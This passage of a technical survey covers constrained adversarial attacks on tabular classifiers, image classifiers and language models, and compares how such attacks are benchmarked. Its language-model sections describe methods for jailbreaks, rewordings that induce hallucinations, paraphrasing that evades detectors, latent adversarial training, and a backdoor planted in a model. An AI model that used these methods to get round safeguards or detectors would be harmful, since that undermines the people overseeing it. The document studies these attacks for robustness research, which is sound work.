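Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, applied CAA to TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These models are pretrained on synthetic tables and classify new records using labelled examples given as input, without further training. Their robust accuracy was 9.0% and 10.2%, respectively, on loans, 25.2% and 20.2% on phishing addresses, and about 31% each on intensive-care records. STG, the most robust network in the comparison, scored 52.6%, 56.9% and 63.6% on the same tasks. Replacing the labelled examples with adversarial ones raised one foundation model's robust accuracy on loans from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%.

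A different approach pulls each record back towards realistic data during the attack. CARDIFF, the method in Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternates PGD steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. Each denoising step also moves the record down the gradient of its squared violations. The results on the loan data were:

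| Attack | Robust accuracy | Squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

None of the violations is zero, and the robust accuracies apparently count invalid records as successful attacks. The 2024 results excluded such records, so CAPGD's large violation does not contradict them. Squaring also means that a few records that badly break the rules can dominate the violation figure. Still, the large violation shows how much CAPGD relies on the final check. CARDIFF needs smooth rules, so it cannot directly enforce categories or if-then rules.

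For rules written out by hand, CAA therefore remains the strongest attack on these datasets, although its fast gradient stage still fails on large systems of equations. The 2026 tests by Silva and colleagues use other data, but they show how much an attack's measured success depends on how the rules are treated. An attack that ignored the rules changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, and the version that applied them afterwards changed 42.9%. Their software then reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%, but this is not the share of records that are valid, because the software multiplies the rate by a factor that shrinks as the typical perturbation grows.

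### One perturbation for many records

Constrained Adversarial Perturbation (Nishad and colleagues, 2025) searches for a single perturbation δ that works on a whole set of records. An attacker can then apply δ to new records without another search. The method minimises ½‖δ‖² with an augmented Lagrangian. Each record has a separate multiplier and penalty weight for each rule, plus one more pair for the requirement that its label change. With 400 records and ten rules, there are 4,400 multipliers.

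All penalty weights start at 1. At regular intervals, the program increases the weights of the constraints that still fail, up to a cap such as 10,000. It returns the perturbation that gave the most valid successes on the 400 records. But on three of the five datasets, Nishad and colleagues kept the penalty weights at 1 because this worked well, so only the multipliers adapted.

They compared the method with two others. UAP builds a shared perturbation from repeated DeepFool steps and ignores the rules, while ConAML adds a projection that can handle only linear rules. The table shows the share of 3,000 new records that were both valid and misclassified after adding noise with an ℓ2 limit of 0.4. It also shows the search times of the two methods that enforce rules.

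| Dataset | New method | ConAML | UAP | Time, new method | Time, ConAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 18.5 s | 843 s |
| Network intrusion | 58.3% | 10.3% | 4.4% | 7.3 s | 415 s |
| Medical devices | 75.4% | 35.1% | 0% | 3.6 s | 416 s |
| Water treatment | 49.6% | 10.7% | 0% | 2.6 s | 458 s |
| Water distribution | 12.2% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.3 s | 415 s |

The payment formula may explain why loans are so difficult. Lowering the amount by $430 must lower the payment by $14.28 on a 36-month loan at 1% a month, but by $9.57 on a 60-month loan. The same perturbation for every loan can't do both, so it must either leave the amount and payment unchanged or break the rule for some borrowers.

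A version of Nishad and colleagues' method that computes a separate perturbation for each record succeeded on 45.2% of loans, compared with 19.4% for MOEVA with a small population. With ten times the population and about twice as many iterations for both methods, MOEVA succeeded on 69.4% and the per-record version on 56.6%. At these larger settings, the two were within about one percentage point of each other on the other four datasets. Nishad and colleagues did not compare their method with CAPGD or CAA.

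The problem Nishad and colleagues state requires every record to be valid and misclassified, but no perturbation they found came close to that. They treat the rules as hard constraints only when counting successes, where they exclude any record that breaks a rule. They do not report the remaining violations separately, so a failed record may have broken a rule, kept its label, or both.

Some of the rules are also weak. For the two water systems, Nishad and colleagues had no written rules, so they learned one from normal sensor readings. They found weighted sums of the readings that stay near zero in normal operation, added these sums together, and required the total to be at most one standard deviation above its normal mean. If the total is roughly Gaussian, about 16% of normal readings would fail. Yet a reading passes if its total is far below the mean, or if two of its sums are off by opposite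 amounts, because these cancel.

### Valid records and possible changes

The altered record alone is enough to check whether the data is valid, but checking whether the attacker could have made the changes also requires the original. For example, if the lender sets the interest rate, a loan file with a lower rate and a matching payment is valid, but the applicant cannot produce it. Simonetto and colleagues therefore hold fixed 19 loan features that Lending Club controls. In the botnet data, 324 of the 756 features are fixed, and the attacker may increase the number of connections but not decrease it.

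Many studies cover only one of the two kinds. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, found that 38 considered structural rules and 33 considered which features can change. Leaving out either kind makes a model look more vulnerable than it is, because the attack's successes then include records that could not exist or that no attacker could create.

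Rules can also be too strict and reject real records. The loan dataset limits each feature to the range in its training data, so an unusually large but genuine loan counts as invalid. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) judge a set of rules by its soundness (impossible records break the rules) and its completeness (real records satisfy them). Their system learns rules from data and tolerates a few exceptions, so that one faulty record does not cause it to discard a useful rule. It then attacks the model and uses a solver to make the result satisfy the rules while trying to preserve the wrong label. Djilani and colleagues could not use the system on their benchmarks because its rule-learning step does not scale to the number of rules involved.

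After finding a record that passes both kinds of rule, an attacker who wants to evade a phishing detector must still build a web page that produces the record's numbers. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this step and found that records from their method could be turned into real pages more often than records from earlier methods.

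## How are constraints imposed when the model under attack is a language model?

The most important constraint on text is that a reworded question must keep its meaning, and nobody can write that as a formula. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter, so an attacker can only swap, add or remove them. Even a 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ variants.

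An attacker can keep the meaning exactly the same by changing only how the text is split into tokens. A program can split the same word in several ways, but a model normally sees only one of them in training. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that random splits of unchanged text lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8%. An attacker who rewords the text needs a measurable substitute for "same meaning".

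### Substitutes for "same meaning"

A common substitute compares embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes for two texts. Their cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) makes a minimum similarity, such as 0.9, a hard constraint. Without it, the adversary in one example would choose a nonsensical message, with a similarity of 0.735, over a meaningful one. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) treats similarity as a soft constraint. It trains the attacker on a weighted average of similarity and a reward based on the target model's confidence, so a large enough reward can outweigh a change in meaning.

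A constraint can also be imposed as a yes-or-no check. *SECA* (2025) looks for rewordings of a prompt that make a model hallucinate. According to *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the check requires that the original and the rewording entail each other, and that the rewording be coherent and neither add nor omit information. Such a check has no gradient, so the search proposes complete rewordings and discards those that fail. If the checker makes a mistake, the search can keep a rewording that violates the constraint or discard one that satisfies it.

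### Perturbing text or hidden states

The vectors that each layer of a model passes to the next are called hidden states. They are continuous, so gradients and projections work on them as they do on images. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, train models against perturbations of these states. With f for the layers before the perturbation and g for the layers after it, they solve

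minimise over θ the sum over (x, y) of the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

This is the training problem of Mądry and colleagues with δ moved inside the network, and the inner search again uses PGD. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed states to the range of values in the current batch, as an image attack clips pixels. In a typical set-up, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embedding layer and three later layers, with an ℓ2 limit of 6.0 and 16 projected steps.

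If a text makes the model fail, a user can cause that failure. A search that finds no such text is only weak evidence that none exists, because it covers a tiny share of the variants. A harmful hidden-state perturbation may not correspond to any text. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs cannot produce some hidden states, and they do not assume that an attacker can reach those states. They use the perturbations to prepare a model for unforeseen failures.

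If no perturbation within the limit caused a failure, every text whose hidden states fall within the limit would be safe. But PGD cannot prove that no such perturbation exists, and a paraphrase may have hidden states outside the limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training, so researchers have to test whether training on hidden states also protects the model against text attacks.

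In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed only the prompt's hidden states in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, at four layers with a separate ℓ2 limit for each. With refusal training alone, five kinds of text attack succeeded between 1.0% and 14.3% of the time. Adding perturbations of embeddings and hidden states to the training reduced these rates to between 0% and 6.8%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On a Llama 2 model, their training needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than a method that searches for text attacks during training.

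Casper and colleagues found a much smaller benefit for a text classifier. On adversarial texts written by people, hidden-state training beat embedding training by 1.1% on a measure that combines ordinary and robust performance. In some configurations, either kind of training made a language model more susceptible to a backdoor planted earlier.

### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

A limit on the norm of δ is not defined in terms of meaning. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) therefore makes the norm the objective and constrains the model's loss instead. Its method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), treats a perturbed hidden state as a paraphrase that is not written in words.

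For a query x with a reference response y, let J₀ be the language-modelling loss, the negative log-probability that the model assigns to y, usually averaged over its tokens. Let J_δ be the same loss after adding δ to the hidden states at one layer. The inner problem is

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε.

Fu and Barez maximise the norm because, across 100 queries with ten paraphrases each, the paraphrase with the worst response tended to lie further from the original query in the hidden space of a Llama 2 model. Distance is a weak guide, though, since its rank correlation with the drop in response quality was 0.36. They limit the loss because a paraphrase with the same meaning usually does not raise it much.

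Like a limit on a perceptual distance, this one has no simple projection, because the allowed set depends on every layer after the perturbation. Fu and Barez therefore use the Lagrangian

−‖δ‖ + λ(|J_δ − J₀| − ε)

and alternate two updates:

1. δ ← δ − η × (gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to δ)
2. log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_δ − J₀ − ε)

The second line is a dual update on the logarithm of the multiplier λ, which keeps λ positive without truncation. The chain rule introduces a factor of λ into this update, so a small multiplier recovers slowly. For the same small violation, the increase in λ is about 10,000 times smaller when λ is 0.01 than when it is 1.

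After the inner loop, the program holds δ fixed and updates the model's weights to minimise the average of J_δ. It mixes these updates with ordinary fine-tuning.

The stated limit is two-sided, but the printed multiplier update uses the signed change in the loss. Suppose J₀ = 2.00, ε = 0.05, λ = 1 and α = 1.

| Perturbed loss | Violation of the stated limit | J_δ − J₀ − ε | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
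| 2.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.105 |
| 2.02 | none | −0.03 | 0.970 |
| 1.85 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.819 |

In the last row, the perturbation breaks the limit but the multiplier falls, so the update for δ pushes the loss back towards J₀ with less and less weight. The missing absolute value may be a misprint. The omission would matter if a perturbation lowered the loss by adding a hint about the answer, because that would change the query's meaning.

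### Results on RobustAlpacaEval

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces the benchmark RobustAlpacaEval, which Fu and Barez call RobustAlpaca. It contains 100 user queries with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and people checked and revised them for meaning and fluency. A judge model estimates the probability that a response beats one from a reference model. The worst-case win rate is the lowest of the 11 probabilities for each query, averaged over all queries.

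Human review makes the same-meaning requirement a hard constraint, but it limits the search to ten paraphrases of each query. Llama-2-70b-chat's average win rate was 29.18% with one version per query, 13.95% with the worst of five versions, and 9.38% with the worst of 11. More paraphrases could only lower this rate, so the benchmark overestimates the true worst-case win rate.

Fu and Barez compared LAP with ordinary fine-tuning, norm-limited latent adversarial training and several other methods. The table gives worst-case win rates in per cent.

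| Base model | Queries | Fine-tuning | Norm-limited training | LAP | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | 100 | 1.44 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 3.09 |
| Mistral-7b | 100 | 0.01 | 1.38 | 1.59 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-13b | 40 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 4.01 | 2.50 |

LAP gains between 0.5 and 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, but on the first two models at least one other method has a higher worst-case rate. The gains are also small given how few queries the test uses. Changing one response from a certain loss to a certain win raises the rate by 1 point with 100 queries and by 2.5 points with 40, so the largest gain is equivalent to changing fewer than two responses in this way.

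### Does a bounded loss preserve meaning?

Two different questions can make the same answer equally likely. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" both lead to "Paris", so replacing one with the other may barely change the loss.

The limit also excludes the paraphrases that matter most, because a paraphrase that makes a good response much less likely raises the loss by more than ε, even if people read both versions the same way. The inner search therefore looks for a distant hidden state at which the model still does well, rather than for the most harmful paraphrase, and relies on the weak correlation between distance and quality. When the constraint holds, the loss under the perturbation is at most ε above the ordinary loss, so the outer step has little to correct.

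The constraint helped in training. In an ablation on Llama-3-8b, the worst-case win rate was 4.98% with the full method and 1.56% with λ fixed at zero. This is evidence that the constraint is useful, but not that it preserves meaning. In the main comparison, the full method scored only 1.99% on the same base model. The gap between its two scores, about 3 percentage points, is larger than the gain reported in the main comparison.

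The limit ε also did not control the size of the perturbation. Fu and Barez tried ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and the perturbation's norm grew steadily each time. The multiplier rose at 0.01 and fell at 0.10, which suggests that the loss, on average, exceeded the limit at 0.01 and stayed within it at 0.10. The final size apparently depended more on the number of steps than on ε. The perturbed query has no words, so nobody can settle the question by reading it.

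### Relaxed tokens and rounding

An attack on text has to end with real tokens. To use gradients during the search, a program can replace each token with a vector of probabilities over the vocabulary. A real token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. The relaxed problem allows any non-negative vector that sums to 1, and the model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities.

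An ordinary gradient step can break both conditions. With three possible tokens, probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), gradient (2, 0, −1) and step size 0.5, it gives (−0.4, 0.3, 0.6), which has a negative entry and sums to 0.5. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies instead of subtracting:

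new pᵢ = pᵢ·exp(−ηgᵢ) / (sum of these products over all tokens).

In the example, the factors are 0.37, 1 and 1.65, and the result is (0.32, 0.44, 0.24). An exponential is always positive, so no entry can become negative, and the division makes the entries sum to 1. The division is also a projection, because it gives the nearest probability vector in KL divergence. Biswas and colleagues prove that the method converges to a critical point if the loss has a sufficiently smooth gradient and the steps are small. The proof does not cover models with kinks in their activation functions or the result after rounding.

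Rounding a relaxed solution picks the token with the highest probability at each position, which can erase all of the improvement in the loss. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings −1 and 1, and the loss is the square of the embedding that the model receives. An equal mixture has embedding 0 and loss 0, the minimum, but rounding it to either token raises the loss to 1.

In real models, rounding a continuous solution to real tokens can also make the attack fail. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the distance to the nearest real tokens is often larger than the error the solution can tolerate. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) finds that small perturbations can change a model's representations substantially and still round back to the original tokens, which leaves the text unchanged.

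One remedy is to add a penalty on entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and to increase its weight during the search so that each vector moves towards one-hot, with all its probability on a single token. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses this penalty to test the robustness of models that grade reasoning steps. The method does not always work. One model's reward fell from 0.658 without added tokens to 0.437 with 100 optimised ones, although the search was meant to raise it.

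### A fluency term or a fluency threshold?

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. Predictable text has a low perplexity. An attack can include perplexity as a weighted term or reject any text above a threshold, and because texts are discrete, the two can lead to different choices. Take three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Attack score | Perplexity |
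|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 300 |
| B | 0.3 | 80 |
| C | 0.2 | 40 |

With a threshold of 100, the attacker chooses B. If the attacker instead maximises the score minus w times the perplexity, the best choice is A for w below 0.0027 and C for w above it, and no value of w makes B the best choice.

Some studies from 2026 measure how well penalty weights control an attack's output. *LBA* (2026) tuned fixed weights on similarity and fluency, and found that shifting weight towards one made the other worse. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) required paraphrases to have an average similarity of 0.85. Fixed weights controlled meaning only imprecisely, while a multiplier reached 0.857. Because the requirement applies to the average, individual paraphrases may still fall below 0.85.

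*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) alters English sentences to make them harder to translate. One version of the method imposes a hard constraint by allowing only whole English words, and adds a weighted term for grammar. The other also allows word fragments and uses only soft terms for fluency, then runs a second search to lower perplexity.

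| Text | Perplexity | Automatic translation score | Grammar | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Whole words only | 224.9 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Fragments, then lower perplexity | 68.5 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The soft version matched the original texts on perplexity, but people rated it lowest. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the constraint type, and the ratings cover only 25 original texts. The experiment still shows that optimising a measure of fluency can improve the score without making the text more natural. Fluent text can also lose the original meaning. One news sentence about the Iraq Study Group became a sentence about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market.

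A perplexity threshold gives every attack the same limit. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses one to compare attacks across models, and computes perplexity from the frequency of short token sequences so that the result does not depend on the model under attack. But a threshold can accept unnatural text and reject natural text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found some of the lowest perplexities for a text made of repetitions and the highest for a well-formed one with an unusual word. Ordinary technical or multilingual prompts can also have a high perplexity (*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, 2026), so a strict threshold would reject text that real users write.

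## Which methods do better when tested under the same conditions?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced one of the attacks, and each paper chose its own models, settings and running times. In the paper that introduced ALMA, for example, the Carlini–Wagner attack computed 78 times as many gradients per CIFAR-10 image as ALMA. When two attacks differ this much in computation, the noise each one finds depends on how long it ran as well as on its method.

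### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison first requires giving each attack the same amount of computation, measured in passes through the model. Counting iterations is not enough because attacks can use different numbers of passes per iteration. DDN and FMN take one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while some implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack take two backward passes when one would be enough. Restarts and searches over penalty weights multiply the number of passes.

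The attacks should also start from the same point. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) uses the same images, noise budget, random seed and, where possible, initial perturbation for the attacks in its main comparison. It treats runs with other noise budgets as descriptive only.

Every attack needs the same tolerance for constraint violations, and the tester should check each returned perturbation. Suppose the limit on a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 0.5. Attack A never exceeds it, while attack B uses a solver that accepts a violation of up to 0.01. The table shows the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation that changed the label on each of five invented images.

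| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| 3 | none found | 0.506 |
| 4 | none found | 0.509 |
| 5 | none found | none found |
| Robust accuracy without a check | 60% | 20% |
| Robust accuracy if noise above 0.5 counts as a failure | 60% | 80% |

Without the check, B looks far stronger than A, but it is weaker within the limit. The tester could also shorten B's perturbations to 0.5 and run the model again, since some may still work. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) includes the check by counting an attack as successful only if the label changes and the noise is within the limit.

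Comparing attacks at a single noise limit can be misleading, as it can be for models. Suppose attack A fools a model with noise of length 0.4 on one image and 1.0 on another, while attack B uses 0.6 on both. A succeeds on more images at a limit of 0.5, but B does at 0.7. Measuring success at every limit avoids having to choose one. It also exposes broken attacks, because an attack with no limit should succeed on every image.

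### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, applies most of these rules. It tests 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, against five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Some of the networks are undefended, and the rest are defended in different ways. Each attack gets 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

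The benchmark limits each attack to 2,000 passes by wrapping the model in a program that counts them, which leaves the attack's code unchanged. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack keeps running but gets no new information. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return the last one instead.

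Attacks with a fixed noise limit need a search to find the smallest limit at which they succeed. AttackBench runs each attack ten times, doubling the limit after a failure and halving it after a success. Once it has one limit that fails and one that works, it narrows the gap by bisection. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, leaving about 100 steps for each.

The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any tested attack found on each image. Plot robust accuracy against the noise limit. The area under this curve equals the average length of the noise found, counting zero for images that the model misclassifies anyway. Let ε₀ be the limit at which the best results bring robust accuracy to zero, and let p be the model's accuracy on unaltered images. Then

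optimality = (p·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (p·ε₀ − area for the best results).

For five images whose best lengths are 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, p is 0.8, ε₀ is 2.0, and the best area is 0.92. An attack that finds 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0 has an area of 1.0, so its optimality is (1.6 − 1.0)/(1.6 − 0.92), or 88%.

The optimality score depends heavily on the most robust image. If both the best result and this attack needed a noise length of 20 instead of 2.0 on the last image, the same errors on the other images would give a score of 99%. Attacks with similar high scores can therefore differ considerably in noise length.

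### Where the attacks ranked

The next table compares the three approaches by their highest average optimality on CIFAR-10, using the standings that Cinà and colleagues published in 2025. PDGD and PDPGD are primal-dual attacks, which update the perturbation and a multiplier together. EAD is a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that penalises both the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 norm. The Carlini–Wagner figures are averages of the scores on the five networks.

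| Norm | Projection | Multiplier | Fixed penalty weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD, 90.9% | PDPGD, 93.2% | EAD, 70.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% | PDGD, 91.7% | Carlini–Wagner, 81.8% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with target labels, 97.6% | PDPGD, 90.8% | Carlini–Wagner, 63.0% |

Projection and multiplier attacks perform similarly under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but projection attacks do better under ℓ∞, where projection is simplest. The differences are smaller on ImageNet. Under ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, ALMA 92.5% and EAD 90.7%. Under ℓ2, DDN again scored highest, with 98.6%. For ℓ0, which counts changed components, the specialised attack σ-zero scored highest on both datasets, with 98.4% and 99.8%.

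The penalty attacks had to fit their search for a weight into the 2,000 passes, so their low scores show that they are inefficient on a small budget. They might rank differently with unlimited time, since the full Carlini–Wagner search found slightly shorter noise on MNIST than 100 steps of DDN did.

A method's performance can also vary widely between networks, which an average doesn't show. In Cinà and colleagues' extended results for ℓ2, ALMA scored 98.9% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and came first on one of the adversarially trained networks, with 98.4%. But on a network whose defence makes gradients unreliable, it scored only 37.6%, compared with 83.2% for DDN and 95.8% for the best version of Auto-PGD. ALMA's average over the five networks is 76.0%, lower than the Carlini–Wagner attack's.

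Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks do. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the library ART. The ART version restarts the search five times at every noise limit, which uses up the passes before it can try smaller limits. On ImageNet under ℓ2, one version of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% and the original 36.2%. The higher-scoring version uses the scaled gap between class scores as its loss, while the original uses cross-entropy, but the benchmark did not test whether this explains the whole difference.

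Some of the low scores are also hard to trust. One library's implementation of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass, and "succeeded" on only 5.2% of images for the undefended network. Its listed optimality is 66.2%, although the formula gives zero for an attack that never changes a label. The leading attacks succeed on almost every image, so this problem should have little effect on them.

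Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient so that its length doesn't affect the step size, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size. These patterns come from comparing existing attacks, not from controlled experiments, but they suggest that the step-size rule matters about as much as the choice between projection and a multiplier. Running time can matter too. On ImageNet under ℓ1, PDPGD reached 97.3% in 339 seconds, while Auto-PGD reached 98.0% in 1,086 seconds.

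### Combining attacks

An attack with a lower average can still be useful if it succeeds where others do badly. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide a budget of passes between several attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives one attack more passes, choosing the increase that raises average optimality most per added pass. They chose the allocation on 17 defended models and tested it on 13 others.

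Under ℓ2 with a budget of 4,000 passes, ALMA received 1,000 passes, PDGD 1,400 and a smallest-noise version of Auto-PGD 1,600. With a budget of 12,000, the two multiplier attacks, ALMA and PDGD, received 9,100 in total. DDN received none at either budget, although it was available and had led AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking. Under ℓ1, multiplier attacks received only 800 of the first 4,000 passes, and under ℓ∞ they received none. The rest went to projection-based attacks.

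The next table compares the 12,000-pass combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The second column shows the number of models on which each combination's optimality equaled or exceeded AutoAttack's. The third shows the number on which the combination reduced robust accuracy at the customary noise limit at least as much as AutoAttack did.

| Norm | Over all noise limits | At the customary limit | Average reduction in robust accuracy |
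|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The comparison over all limits somewhat favours the combinations. AutoAttack works at one limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below the straight line between two points, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The comparison at the customary limit suits AutoAttack's design, and under ℓ∞ AutoAttack did slightly better, using at most 6,691 passes per image on average. Under ℓ2, the combination matched or beat it on all 13 models with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,006.

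Some defences can still be compared when they were tested with unequal budgets. More passes can only reduce the size of the smallest noise an attack has found, so they can only lower a model's measured robustness. If a new model already looks weaker after 4,000 passes than an old one does after 12,000, testing the new model for 12,000 passes cannot reverse the order.

### A general solver with stopping tests

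The attacks in AttackBench stop when they have used their allotted passes. PWCF (Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems that can test whether it has finished. PWCF handles both the fixed-limit and smallest-noise problems, and it requires only that gradients exist almost everywhere.

PyGRANSO uses sequential quadratic programming. At the current perturbation, with objective f and constraints cᵢ ≤ 0, it works as follows:

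1. Replace each constraint by its linear approximation, and f by a linear approximation plus a curvature term estimated from earlier gradients.
2. Find the step d that minimises μ·(approximate f) + the sum of the remaining violations.
3. If this step would not reduce the violation enough, lower μ and solve again.
4. Search along d for a step length that brings enough improvement.

The sum in the second line is a hinge penalty, and μ is a weight on the objective, which the solver adjusts automatically. In the linear example with score 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, suppose the solver starts at δ = 0 with μ = 1 and a curvature estimate of 1 in every direction. The first small problem is then the hinge penalty with weight 1, whose minimum is the exact solution, (−1.2, −1.6). The solver needs many such steps for a neural network because the network is not linear.

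These small problems become slow to solve with thousands of constraints, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values that must each stay between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues therefore fold the constraints into one. They compute each violation, max(0, cᵢ), and require the ℓ2 norm of the violations to be zero, which happens only if every value is in range. If the only out-of-range values are 1.03 and −0.04, the violations are 0.03 and 0.04 and the norm is 0.05. Folding adds a kink to the constraint function, which PyGRANSO can handle.

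PWCF folds an ℓ∞ noise limit in the same way. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm involves only the largest component, so a solver that used it directly might correct one pixel at a time. PWCF also caps the loss just above the value at which an attack succeeds, because otherwise the solver may keep raising the loss without meeting the noise limit. To avoid poor starting points, it makes ten short runs and continues only the most promising one.

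PyGRANSO stops when the total violation and a measure of stationarity are both below a tolerance, usually 0.01. A point is stationary if, to a first approximation, no small allowed step improves the objective. PyGRANSO tests this by combining gradients from recent iterates, because a single gradient may not shrink near a kink. If it reaches the maximum number of iterations first, it reports both values so the user can decide whether to continue.

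A solution can pass both tests without being the best one. Liang and colleagues give the example of maximising max(0, x)² for x between −1 and 1. The point x = 0 is stationary because the slope there is zero, but the loss there is 0, and the maximum is 1, at x = 1.

### Do fixed iteration counts stop attacks too early?

AutoAttack's default of 100 iterations often stops Auto-PGD before it reaches its highest loss. Liang and colleagues found the same for FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest noise by repeatedly approximating the decision boundary as linear. Even 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on larger photographs were not always enough.

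A higher loss after iteration 100 may not change Auto-PGD's result, because the model may already be misclassifying the input. But FAB minimises the length of the noise, so stopping it early leads to an overestimate of the model's robustness.

### PWCF against Auto-PGD

Liang and colleagues compared the two solvers on networks available in 2023. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent after each solver had run with both cross-entropy and the gap between scores. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

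| Dataset and noise limit | Auto-PGD | PWCF | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 limit 12 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 80.92 | 80.87 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 0.03 | 67.33 | 68.17 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 limit 4.7 | 40.86 | 40.60 | 40.46 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ limit 0.016 | 45.20 | 47.72 | 45.12 |

PWCF is slightly ahead under ℓ2 and behind under ℓ∞. Its lead of 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much. Perturbations of length 0.5 lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 14 points, an average of 0.27 points for every 0.01 of length. If attacks with perturbations up to 0.51 long were counted, the extra 0.01 alone could explain the lead.

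With an ℓ∞ limit, the effect of a 0.01 tolerance depends on how the violation is distributed. Each value can exceed the limit by only 0.00018 if the violation is spread evenly over 3,072 values, but a single value can exceed it by 0.01, a third of the limit, if the whole violation falls there.

The loss made a much larger difference than the solver. With cross-entropy alone, PWCF left the ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy at 88.71%, close to its normal accuracy of 90.81%. Liang and colleagues think the cross-entropy gradient grew so large that it outweighed the constraint.

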